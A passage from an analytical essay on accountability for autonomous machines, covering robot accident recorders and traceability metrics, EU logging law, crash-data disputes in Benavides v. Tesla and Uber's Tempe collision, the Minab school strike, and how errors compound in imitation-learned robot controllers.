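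This was a first draft for comment, and it had to suit very different robots, some of which have no camera. That justifies most of the optional fields, but it hardly justifies making the version number optional. The checksum also protects only weakly against fraud, because the draft calls for a non-cryptographic one. Anyone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

A recorder gives investigators data, but they still have to work out what caused what. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators link events in a graph and apply a counterfactual test to each link, asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

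They apply it to a fictional case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls off a chair while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to call for help. The robot's log does not record the fall, but it does record repeated losses of connection to the hub that links the sensors in her flat, bad data from the robot's own sensors, and several spoken requests by the robot for help with the connection, which Rose presumably did not understand. The cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required, and this had almost certainly damaged the sensors.

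The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but did fail to raise the alarm. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet, but removing that event from the graph does not change the outcome, because the bracelet relied on the same broken connection. Without this counterfactual test, an investigator might well have blamed Rose for the missing alarm.

The case also shows that naming one responsible person may be of little use. The cleaner followed instructions, the complex had a sensible reason for infection control, and the maker built a robot that reported a technical fault to the person least able to fix it. Philosophers who write about a "tracing condition" for human control ask for more than a name, as a later section explains.

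Aviation investigators separate finding causes from assigning blame. The information they collect in major investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or sue companies. According to Winfield and colleagues, this is because staff speak openly only if their words will not be used against them. This is a good way to prevent the next accident, but an injured person may need a second investigation, with less cooperative witnesses, before she can hold anyone accountable.

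Investigators can also study near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt. Airlines and hospitals each examine hundreds or thousands of minor incidents and near misses a year. A robot's log would suit this work because an engineer could search it for every check that passed by only a few centimetres. Records can therefore help people prevent harm, at least from faults that leave some sign in the log.

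### A staged accident

Winfield's group has tested its recorder in staged accidents with volunteers. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024, involving a powered arm exoskeleton that helps its wearer lift heavy things. In the scenario, Paul, who wears the exoskeleton in a warehouse, gets into a scuffle with his supervisor Mike, and Mike falls. Paul later goes back to work alone, and a box drops on his face. Two investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and read the log.

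They were confident about the falling box because every value in the log had gone to zero at the time of the accident, which they took as clear evidence of a power failure. A broken connection between the exoskeleton and the laptop that stored its data might have looked similar, but Paul also said that the device had stopped responding, and the paramedic had been unable to move his arm.

The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which supported Paul. But they had little confidence in this finding because the recorder had not captured data from the sensors that detect the wearer's muscle activity, due to an unplanned fault. The recorder also took only one reading a second. A shove can begin and end between two readings, so an investigator should be careful about concluding from such a log that the arm did not move.

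The exoskeleton follows its wearer's muscles and is not an autonomous machine, so the exercise tested the recorder and the investigators, but not whether a log can help people understand a learned controller.

### What 98.6% traceability measures

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, tries to build the record into the way a robot decides. The framework, TRACE, has four layers:

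- The first lists the objects around the robot, each with the sensor readings that support it.
- The second infers things that no sensor reports directly, such as whether an aisle is blocked.
- The third compares possible actions and stores the rejected ones, together with the conditions under which the robot would have chosen them.
- The fourth compares the intended movement with the actual one.

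In one simulated scene, a worker was 1.5 metres away and the robot stopped. The log contained the distance, an estimated collision risk of 0.70, and a note that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least two metres away. This log is more useful than a camera picture to someone judging whether the robot behaved acceptably. They could also judge the two-metre threshold before the robot starts work.

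Temel reports "evidence traceability" of 98.6%. For a single decision, the measure is:

*evidence traceability = factors with a documented link to a sensor reading / all factors in the decision*

A decision scores 75% if one of its four factors has lost its link. The 98.6% is the average over 500 simulated decisions in five warehouse scenes.

All of Temel's measures use only what the system logged, so a factor missing from the log cannot lower the score. If a learned controller also responded to the colour of the floor, but nobody had listed floor colour as a factor, the score could still be 100%. The score therefore shows how complete the record is for the listed factors, not whether the record contains the real causes.

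This may not matter much for the simulated robot, which seems to choose between stopping and slowing down using explicit thresholds. Temel writes that TRACE can work with neural networks if the robot's modules expose the detected objects and candidate actions. A controller like π0.5 turns pictures into motor commands without producing such lists, so TRACE would have little to record between the picture and the command.

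The number also depends on failure rates that Temel chose. For example, the simulation corrupted 3% of the links to evidence and lost 2% of the causal links, so a score in the high nineties is roughly what we would expect. Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Temel reports that investigators could fully reconstruct 98.1% of decisions, but also that 23 of the 500 records fell short, which would make the share 95.4%. The comparisons with other methods are estimates, because Temel did not run those methods. Temel acknowledges that the framework still needs tests on physical robots, and that nobody has checked whether investigators find its records useful.

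The paper's storage estimate is more informative. At ten decisions a second, one robot would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes of records a day, and a fleet of 100,000 robots would need more than 30 petabytes for six months. Temel suggests keeping full records for 24 hours and then only summaries, except for decisions the system has flagged. This would work for a collision that somebody notices at once. But if a robot fails without flagging it, and an old man mentions a week later that it bumped into him, the full record of the collision will be gone.

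### Recording duties in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, which Temel says include robots that work alongside people. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), Article 12 is meant to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended and met its obligations. Temel adds that the Act requires companies to keep the logs for six months.

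The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from January 2027, requires machines to log interventions and new versions of safety software, and to keep the log for five years. A machine whose behaviour can evolve as it runs must also record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that these data are kept for a year. The regulation provides for these records only so that makers can prove to the authorities that a machine conforms. An injured worker would need another legal route to obtain them.

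UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires cars with these systems to record when the system was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use these times to establish whether the person or the system was driving, which matters for liability. If the system failed to brake, they also need data on what its cameras detected to find out why, and the manufacturer may be the only one that has this data.

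### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The couple had been standing beside his parked truck.

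In *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui use court documents to reconstruct what happened to the car's recording of the crash. The car uploaded the recording to Tesla's servers within moments, received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the recording.

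In October 2024, a hacker working for the lawyers took only minutes to find the data in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the upload. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably deleted the copy on the server, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's later statement in court that it had had the data on its servers all along. The judge did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering it.

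The recording showed both sides that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away, then a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The car had still planned a path straight through the truck. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the recording proved McGee had had time to react, while the victims' lawyer saw it as proof that the car had failed to warn him.

At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds and 116 feet in about 1.3. A driver who first has to look up from the floor has little time to react. But an attentive driver might have noticed the signs and reflectors at the end of the road well before the car detected anything, so the detection distances alone are not enough to decide who is right. The lawyers largely agreed about the sequence of events but disagreed about what a driver and a carmaker owe to people at the roadside.

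In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded $243 million against it, even though McGee had admitted he was wrong to let his phone distract him (Fortune, 2025). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026).

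This car had a human in the loop, because Autopilot requires the driver to watch the road. If it had been a robot taxi, there would have been no driver to sue or question, and the victims would have depended even more on the company's data. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the recording from a car that crashed today.

### The school strike in Minab

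On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths in all.

The US military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, to help select targets. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

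The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an official investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by November 26. The military may well have a detailed log of the whole operation, but the public cannot yet trace the strike to a database entry, a recommendation or an officer.

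As far as is publicly known, Maven was a decision-support system. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If so, investigators still have to find out what the system showed that person, how old the information was and how long she had to check it. A log that contains only her approval would make her look responsible for a mistake she may have been unable to notice.

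Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used…* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He too said that a human makes the final decision. If Claude did contribute to the error, the engineers who could correct the model have not seen its inputs or output and cannot replay them.

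## What changes when the output is an action

According to step 3, when a machine's output is an action, no person reviews its choice before it takes effect. This isn't true of every action, since a robot arm could need a surgeon's approval before each cut. Information can also take effect without review, as it would if a bank let a credit score trigger a refusal that nobody reads. So opacity might become more serious because the output is a movement, or because nobody reviews it. The example of the guard and the weapon changes both at once, so it doesn't separate these two explanations.

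### The same recogniser in two places

Wood and Rebera's recogniser, given the same pictures, mistakes unarmed people for threats just as often when it is in the weapon as when it shows its labels on the guard's screen. The weapon is worse only because of what happens after the recogniser labels a person.

A guard who checks a recogniser's alerts against the footage can catch its mistakes. Suppose the recogniser wrongly flags one person in 1,000, and guards miss one in 20 of these mistakes. Guards would then wrongly stop one person in 20,000, while a weapon that fires on every alert would wrongly fire on one in 1,000. If the guard's screen showed only the word "threat", she would have nothing to check it against and would catch few mistakes.

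She can also decline to act on a correct label. Wood and Rebera mention the "naked soldier", an enemy who is a legitimate target but whom a soldier may hesitate to shoot because he is bathing or enjoying the sun. A recogniser trained to find combatants would label him correctly, and the weapon would fire.

The army could try to replace the guard with limits on where and when the weapon may operate. Wood and Rebera think opacity makes this difficult, because users may not know which mistakes are possible or what causes them. If nobody has discovered that the recogniser mistakes umbrellas for rifles, the army won't know to forbid using the weapon in the rain. It could still set some limits, such as keeping the weapon away from people altogether, without knowing how the weapon might misidentify them.

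If the guard detains the man by mistake, she can release him ten minutes later with an apology, but nobody can take back a shot. Wood and Rebera point out that the weapon may also be out of radio range, and then nobody can halt an attack once it has begun. Even with a perfect connection, moving things take time to stop. The warehouse robot in the earlier example travels another 0.45 metres after its brakes engage. Effects also differ in how far people can undo them, and this doesn't depend only on movement. People can mop up spilled soup, but once a program has published a medical file, nobody can make the public forget it.

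The man in front of the camera never agreed to the risk in either version, because the guard's review lowers his risk without his permission. But machines that move tend to endanger people whom nobody could have asked. A lender's program mostly affects people who applied for a loan, whereas a car can hit anyone standing at the roadside, as one hit Naibel Benavides Leon.

When an autonomous weapon fires, it changes what its camera will record next. People run, fall or take cover, and the next picture may resemble very little in the training data. A label that is only shown on a screen leaves the scene as it was, so one wrong label doesn't make another more likely.

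### How one error leads to more

Suppose a controller errs with probability *e* at each of *T* steps. If its outputs don't affect its later inputs, the expected number of errors is *eT*. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how much higher this number can be when outputs do affect later inputs, for controllers trained to imitate an expert's demonstrations. In their analysis, *e* is the average error rate in the situations the expert reached.

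With *e* = 0.0001 and *T* = 100, the figures are:

- *outputs do not affect later inputs: eT = 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01*
- *worst case when they do: eT² = 0.0001 × 100² = 1*

A hundred steps are not many, since the robot model π0.5 produces 50 commands in a single pass.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a learner's mistake may lead to observations completely different from those in the demonstrations. They also note that some problems reach the bound. This can happen when all the controller's errors on the expert's situations occur at the first step. Because *e* is an average over 100 steps, the chance of an error at that step is 100*e*, or 0.01. If the error takes the machine somewhere the expert never went, and the controller then errs at every step, the run contains 100 errors, so the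 expected number of errors is 0.01 × 100 = 1. If errors are equally likely at every step, the expected number is about 0.5, because a later error leaves fewer steps for further errors.

An expected value of 1 error per run is an average. In this worst case, 99 runs out of 100 have no errors and the other is wrong from beginning to end. An engineer who has watched fifty clean runs would know very little about how badly a run can fail.

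Errors grow more slowly if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues give a bound of *uTe*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a good driver could get the car back into its lane within a few steps, *u* is small and the errors grow only in proportion to *T*.

But this bound requires *e* to be the error rate in situations the controller itself gets into, so the controller needs training in those situations. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger to provide it. The controller drives, the expert states what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the engineers add her answers to the data and retrain, repeating the process several times. The method worked well in a racing game, where crashes are harmless. With a real car, it requires letting a partly trained controller drive,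 which risks a real crash.

### Leaving the training range

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues describe two ways a system can leave the range of its training. Its inputs may take values that the training examples covered too thinly or not at all. The paper's example is the 2008 financial crisis, when bell curves that fitted ordinary market days failed badly for extreme events. The situation may also change in a respect for which the system has no sensors. In both cases the world changes around the system, but a machine that acts can also move itself out of range. This is why *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack (2026)* calls unfamiliar states something a robot model "can create".

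*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in a simulated task, opening the bottom drawer of a cabinet. The human demonstrators moved the gripper down to the handle, waited for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. During the wait the picture hardly changes. A controller that uses only the current picture can't tell whether the wait has just begun or is about to end, so at each step it learns to pull with a certain probability. It departs from the demonstrations at this point, and an error in timing that a person would barely notice leads it into positions that none of them contain.

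*FLARE* (2026) distinguishes states in which the task has gone off course from states in which only the robot arm's pose is new. In the second case, the robot only has to try again from where it is, but many models fail because the pose is unfamiliar.

Robot models rarely recover from failures on their own. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often models did so during a task. The best, π0.5, recovered in 30.77% of opportunities, and SmolVLA in 3.23%. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* adds a mechanism that detects a likely failure and tries to reverse part of the shift, without retraining the model. This reduced failures by an average of 20 to 26% across four sets of simulated tasks, which is useful, but most failures remained.

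### Discrete choices and continuous movements

Since 2024, researchers have found that the bound of *eT²* is too pessimistic for some machines and too optimistic for others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training with logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more when it gave the expert's actual choice a lower probability. They proved that with this loss the shortfall grows only linearly with *T* for a given number of demonstrations. The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the model can represent her rule and uses the same weights at every step. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator do worse relative to the expert.

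Proofs of this kind assume that a controller can match the expert exactly most of the time. A chess program can do this, because it either plays the expert's move or doesn't. A controller that turns a steering wheel will practically always be off by some fraction of a degree. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small deviations can grow exponentially:

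*error in operation ≥ constant × 1.05^T × error on the demonstrations*

A deviation that grows by 5% per step is multiplied by 1.05^*T* after *T* steps, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. It describes the size of a deviation, so it isn't directly comparable with Ross and Bagnell's count of mistakes. But it outgrows any factor of *T* or *T²* as *T* increases.

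In the proof, any disturbance to the physical system dies away if the controller does nothing. But the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and a controller that imitates the expert well must make corrections that destabilise one of them. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, random commands, or no commands at all, eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned controllers did.

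The system used in the theorem was deliberately made difficult, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot moved continuously without exponential growth in its errors. The theorem also covers only fairly simple controllers, which respond smoothly to the current state alone and have the same randomness in every state. Most newer robot models are more complicated. But if the physical system is itself unstable, as a two-legged robot is, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for every method that learns from demonstrations alone.

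Engineers could make movements discrete by rounding every command to one of a fixed set. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can compound too.

The more common remedy is action chunking, in which the controller plans several movements from one picture and carries them out before using a new one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if disturbances die away by themselves. For systems in which they don't, it proves that adding random noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations helps, so that the data include slightly wrong positions and the expert's corrections.

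Lazzati and colleagues' analysis makes it easier to see why looking less often can help. They assume a system that never magnifies a deviation by itself. In the worst case, the existing deviation carries over to the next step and the controller reacts by adding another just as large, so the deviation doubles at every step and grows by a factor of 2^*T* over *T* steps. With chunks of *k* movements, the controller reacts only to the deviation at the start of each chunk. Each movement can add that amount once, so the deviation grows by a factor of up to *k* + 1 per chunk, or (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*) overall. Over 100 steps, this is a factor of about 26 billion with chunks of ten, compared with about 10^30 when the controller reacts at every step.

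Neither number describes a real robot, since a run can't go worse than completely wrong. The improvement in practice is still large. On ten simulated tasks, controllers that chose one movement at a time succeeded in 19.8% of attempts, and those that used chunks succeeded in 88.7%. Compounding errors explain only part of this gap, because chunks also help a controller reproduce pauses like the one at the drawer handle. The drawback is that the robot acts on outdated information. If a child reaches into the drawer in the middle of a chunk, the robot carries out the remaining movements without taking her into account.

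These proofs assume that the physical system is stable, which Goyal (2026) tested in twelve simulated tasks in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*. Goyal altered a single movement by about the size of the controller's usual error, replayed the remaining movements unchanged, and recorded how far the two paths separated. In demonstrations of lifting an object, the gap grew fast enough to double over 24 steps for 21.1% of the starting points. It shrank by half for none of them, and the rest were unclear or changed less. Over only the first eight steps, the gap grew fast enough to double for 69.7% of the starting points. Deviations therefore tend to grow quickly and then level off.

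In each task, the gap clearly shrank over 24 steps from at most 5.5% of the starting points. Having the controller take a new observation at every step often stopped the gap from growing but rarely reduced it. These results fit neither unlimited exponential growth nor the steady shrinkage that Zhang and colleagues assume for their result on chunks. They are only moderately reassuring, because Goyal introduced one error at a time, while a real controller makes small errors all the time. Even a deviation that levels off at a few centimetres, which is harmless in open space, will make the robot fail if it has to put a key into a lock.

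A robot's hardware also affects how often it fails. In many robots, the learned controller only commands a position, and a simple motor controller pulls each joint towards it like a damped spring. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) calculated that soft, heavily damped settings give the tightest limit on failures and stiff, lightly damped settings give the loosest. Two robots can therefore run the same learned controller, with the same error rate on the same data, but fail at different rates.

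### Trades, text and movements

One could object that little of this depends on physical movement. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues count a trade in an electronic market as an action, and a high-frequency trading program has most of the weapon's troubling features. Nobody reviews its trades, and Wood and Rebera note that no human is fast enough to intervene. Its trades move prices, which then become some of its inputs. A big enough mistake could also lose money for savers who have never heard of the program.

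Errors can compound even when a program neither controls a physical machine nor trades in a market. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, in which a program learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, it receives its own previous prediction instead. With an error rate of 0.0001 and 100 items, the formula for this example gives about 0.5 expected errors, fifty times the error rate multiplied by the number of items (*eT*). Language models also write each word based on their earlier words, but when Foster and colleagues tested text generation, the quality of the imitation depended little on the length of the text.

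Information can also have effects before anyone looks at it. Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues point out that AI systems increasingly form networks and pass information and decisions to one another. A wrong label can then cause a refusal three programs later. A person who follows advice blindly won't catch such errors either.

The objection is right that the filter is missing for any output that takes effect without review, and that errors can compound wherever an output comes back as an input. Compounding is harder to avoid when a machine moves, because movement nearly always changes what its sensors pick up next, and because its commands are continuous quantities, for which errors can grow exponentially in the worst cases. But a program that sets prices also chooses from an almost continuous range, so this last problem isn't exclusive to robots.

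A machine that only gives information can also put people at risk without their consent. Neither the man on the guard's screen nor the saver agreed to anything. When a machine moves, the people at risk are only more likely to be strangers who happen to be nearby.

Irreversibility is the feature most plausibly specific to physical action. An exchange can cancel some mistaken trades, and compensation can replace lost money, but nothing makes up for a death. Information can also do permanent damage, and unreviewed decisions about medical care or benefits can kill. Somebody usually has time to notice those mistakes before the injury happens, but may have none when a machine moves a robot arm or fires a bullet.

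Step 3 is therefore more accurate if it refers to outputs that take effect before anyone reviews them, whether or not they involve physical movement. It then covers the bank's automatic refusal and leaves out the surgeon's robot. Whether an action is physical matters more for step 6, which depends on how bad the consequences could be and whether anyone could repair them.

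## Why people usually intervene only after harm has begun to show

According to step 4, a person can take over or unplug a machine only once somebody has detected bad consequences. This doesn't follow from the definition of an autonomous machine, since someone with an off switch can press it before anything has gone wrong. Whether she presses it in time depends on how quickly the harm arrives, what she can notice beforehand and what the machine does afterwards.

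### The time condition

To prevent harm, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the machine then has to respond. She is in time only if:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act < time to harm*

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, when an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. The car will hit it in about 2.2 seconds. For a braking car, distances are easier to work with than times, because slowing down also postpones the collision. If the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second squared, the warehouse robot's stopping-distance formula, without the margin and with the reaction time as the delay, gives:

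- *person who needs 2.5 seconds: 13.9 × 2.5 + 13.9² / 14 = 48.5 metres*
- *controller that needs 0.3 seconds: 13.9 × 0.3 + 13.9² / 14 = 18 metres*

Only the controller can stop the car before it reaches the obstacle. The person would hit the obstacle at full speed, before her foot reached the brake. If the obstacle were 60 metres away, either could stop the car in time, and at 15 metres neither could.

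The result depends on the 2.5 seconds. The car can stop within 30 metres only if the brakes engage within 1.2 seconds, which an alert driver with her foot over the pedal might manage. A remote operator would find this harder, because the camera picture has to reach her and her command has to travel back. If this takes 0.4 seconds in total, the car covers another 5.6 metres.

Supervising a self-driving car also differs from ordinary driving because the supervisor expects the car to brake by itself, so an obstacle ahead is no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the car normally slows by a gentle 3 metres per second squared. At 50 km/h it would start braking 32 metres before the obstacle, while full braking could still stop it from 13.8 metres away. Even a supervisor who never looks away can't be sure that the car has failed to detect the obstacle until it passes the 32-metre point without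 slowing. She then has 1.3 seconds to get the brakes on. She could brake earlier, but if she did this at every obstacle, she would be driving the car herself.

### Failures without an alarm

An alarm could give the supervisor more time, but some failures don't trigger one. In Or's terms, a failure is silent when an autonomous system acts with high apparent confidence on a picture of the world that is wrong, incomplete or physically impossible. A sensor may have drifted, one object may hide another, or the scene may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the software keeps running normally. The warehouse robot that hit a crate had a working safety check, but the check used an outdated map.

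Under Or's formal definition, a system fails silently when it allows an action that its own rules would forbid if it had accurate information about the world, or when it allows an action without enough evidence that the action is safe. A robot that drives on an outdated map can therefore fail silently even if the aisle is empty. Engineers can use the definition to search the logs for such movements before anyone gets hurt. But nobody can apply the first condition while the machine is running, because that requires knowing the true state of the world, and the machine's information about it is wrong.

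A supervisor takes longer to notice a silent failure, and the first clue may be an odd movement or the collision itself. Displaying the model's confidence would not help much because, as Or argues, a model can assign high probability to an unsafe action.

Designers can make alarms more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. A person who gets too many may learn to ignore them, and a car that brakes automatically may stop hard for a plastic bag and get hit from behind.

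### Attention fades during monitoring

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation. People are bad at this, especially when little happens for long periods. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris reported an experiment with an automated aid for a navigation task. People who had handed more of the decisions to the aid understood the situation less well, and those who understood it less took longer to decide once the aid failed.

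Automation complacency is a drop in performance that occurs because a person does not monitor an automated system closely enough. It can get worse as machines become more reliable. A supervisor who has to correct a car every ten minutes has a reason to watch the road and gets plenty of practice. If she has to correct it only once a year, she gets little practice and has less reason to watch, although that one occasion may be just as dangerous.

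### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who had a steering wheel and a brake pedal. The operator's job was to watch and take over in an emergency, so she was on the loop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

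| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continued at 44 miles an hour |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | No reaction |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | No reaction |
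| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | No reaction |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | System planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | System detected an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounded and system planned a gradual slowdown |
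| 0.02 | – | Operator turned the wheel at 39 miles an hour |

The car slowed slightly before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The system detected Herzberg early but repeatedly mispredicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so this was a silent failure in Or's sense.

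Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent a collision, the system was not designed to brake hard to reduce the impact.

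The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and on the first lap she had looked away for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned the operator that it was switching off, and she had taken control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert would have had to sound about 4.1 seconds before impact for her to stop the car in time with full braking on that road. But at that moment the system classified Herzberg as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path, which gave no grounds for an alert. This rough estimate rests on a single handover, and the operator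 might have reacted faster in an emergency.

An attentive driver would not have needed an alert. The NTSB calculated that Herzberg was within a driver's normal field of view when the car came out of a curve, 243 feet away and 3.9 seconds before the impact, and that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. The 1.9-second figure seems slightly low, because the investigators appear to have subtracted the whole braking time, although braking also delays the collision. Based on the distances, the driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking, just enough for the person in the earlier example.

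Lack of time therefore did not rule out human intervention at Tempe. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She chose to watch television, which differs from losing attention despite making an effort, but Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the videos of its operators. An employer that relies on operators to watch an almost uneventful road alone for hours should expect some of them to look at their phones.

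The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and had an interest in a good result, but in an independent track test the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would have gained nothing from the warning, but automatic braking could still have saved Herzberg.

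This crash did not require an opaque controller. Uber's engineers had written the rules that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and held back the brakes, and anyone with access could have read them. Step 4 can therefore be true of a machine even when step 1 is false. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This claim is plausible, but the engineers revised the software knowing exactly which scene it had to handle.

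### Santa Monica, January 2026

On January 23, 2026, a robot taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Unlike the Tempe car, which had somebody in the driver's seat, the taxi was empty. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was travelling at 17 miles an hour in a 25 zone. It braked but still hit her, and she walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

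A Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan, then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions for moving to the kerb. Waymo calls this remote assistance, meaning that a person gives the car information or advice from a distance. The employee had no part in the braking, and could hardly have helped even with a brake pedal and an instant connection. At 17 miles an hour, with the same brakes as in the earlier example, a person who takes 2.5 seconds to react stops in about 23 metres, and a controller that takes 0.3 seconds stops in 6.4. The NTSB's account doesn't give the distance at which the girl first became visible, but a child who appears between two parked cars may well be closer than 23 metres.

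A person might have made a difference before the girl stepped out. Parents were dropping off children at 8:30 in the morning, and anyone who has driven past a school at that time knows that a car door may open. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough. Its early summary, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes the girl running from behind a double-parked SUV, while the later NTSB account, which draws on video, describes her leaving a queue. In either case a slower car would have had more room to stop, and Waymo's engineers could have considered that months earlier. Whether they should have chosen a lower speed is a moral question as well as a technical one, because driving more slowly makes children safer but lengthens everyone else's journey.

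### The same fault in 3,000 cars

A company that runs thousands of identical cars can learn from the first mistake and correct all the cars. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how long this can take. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses but then drove on too early.

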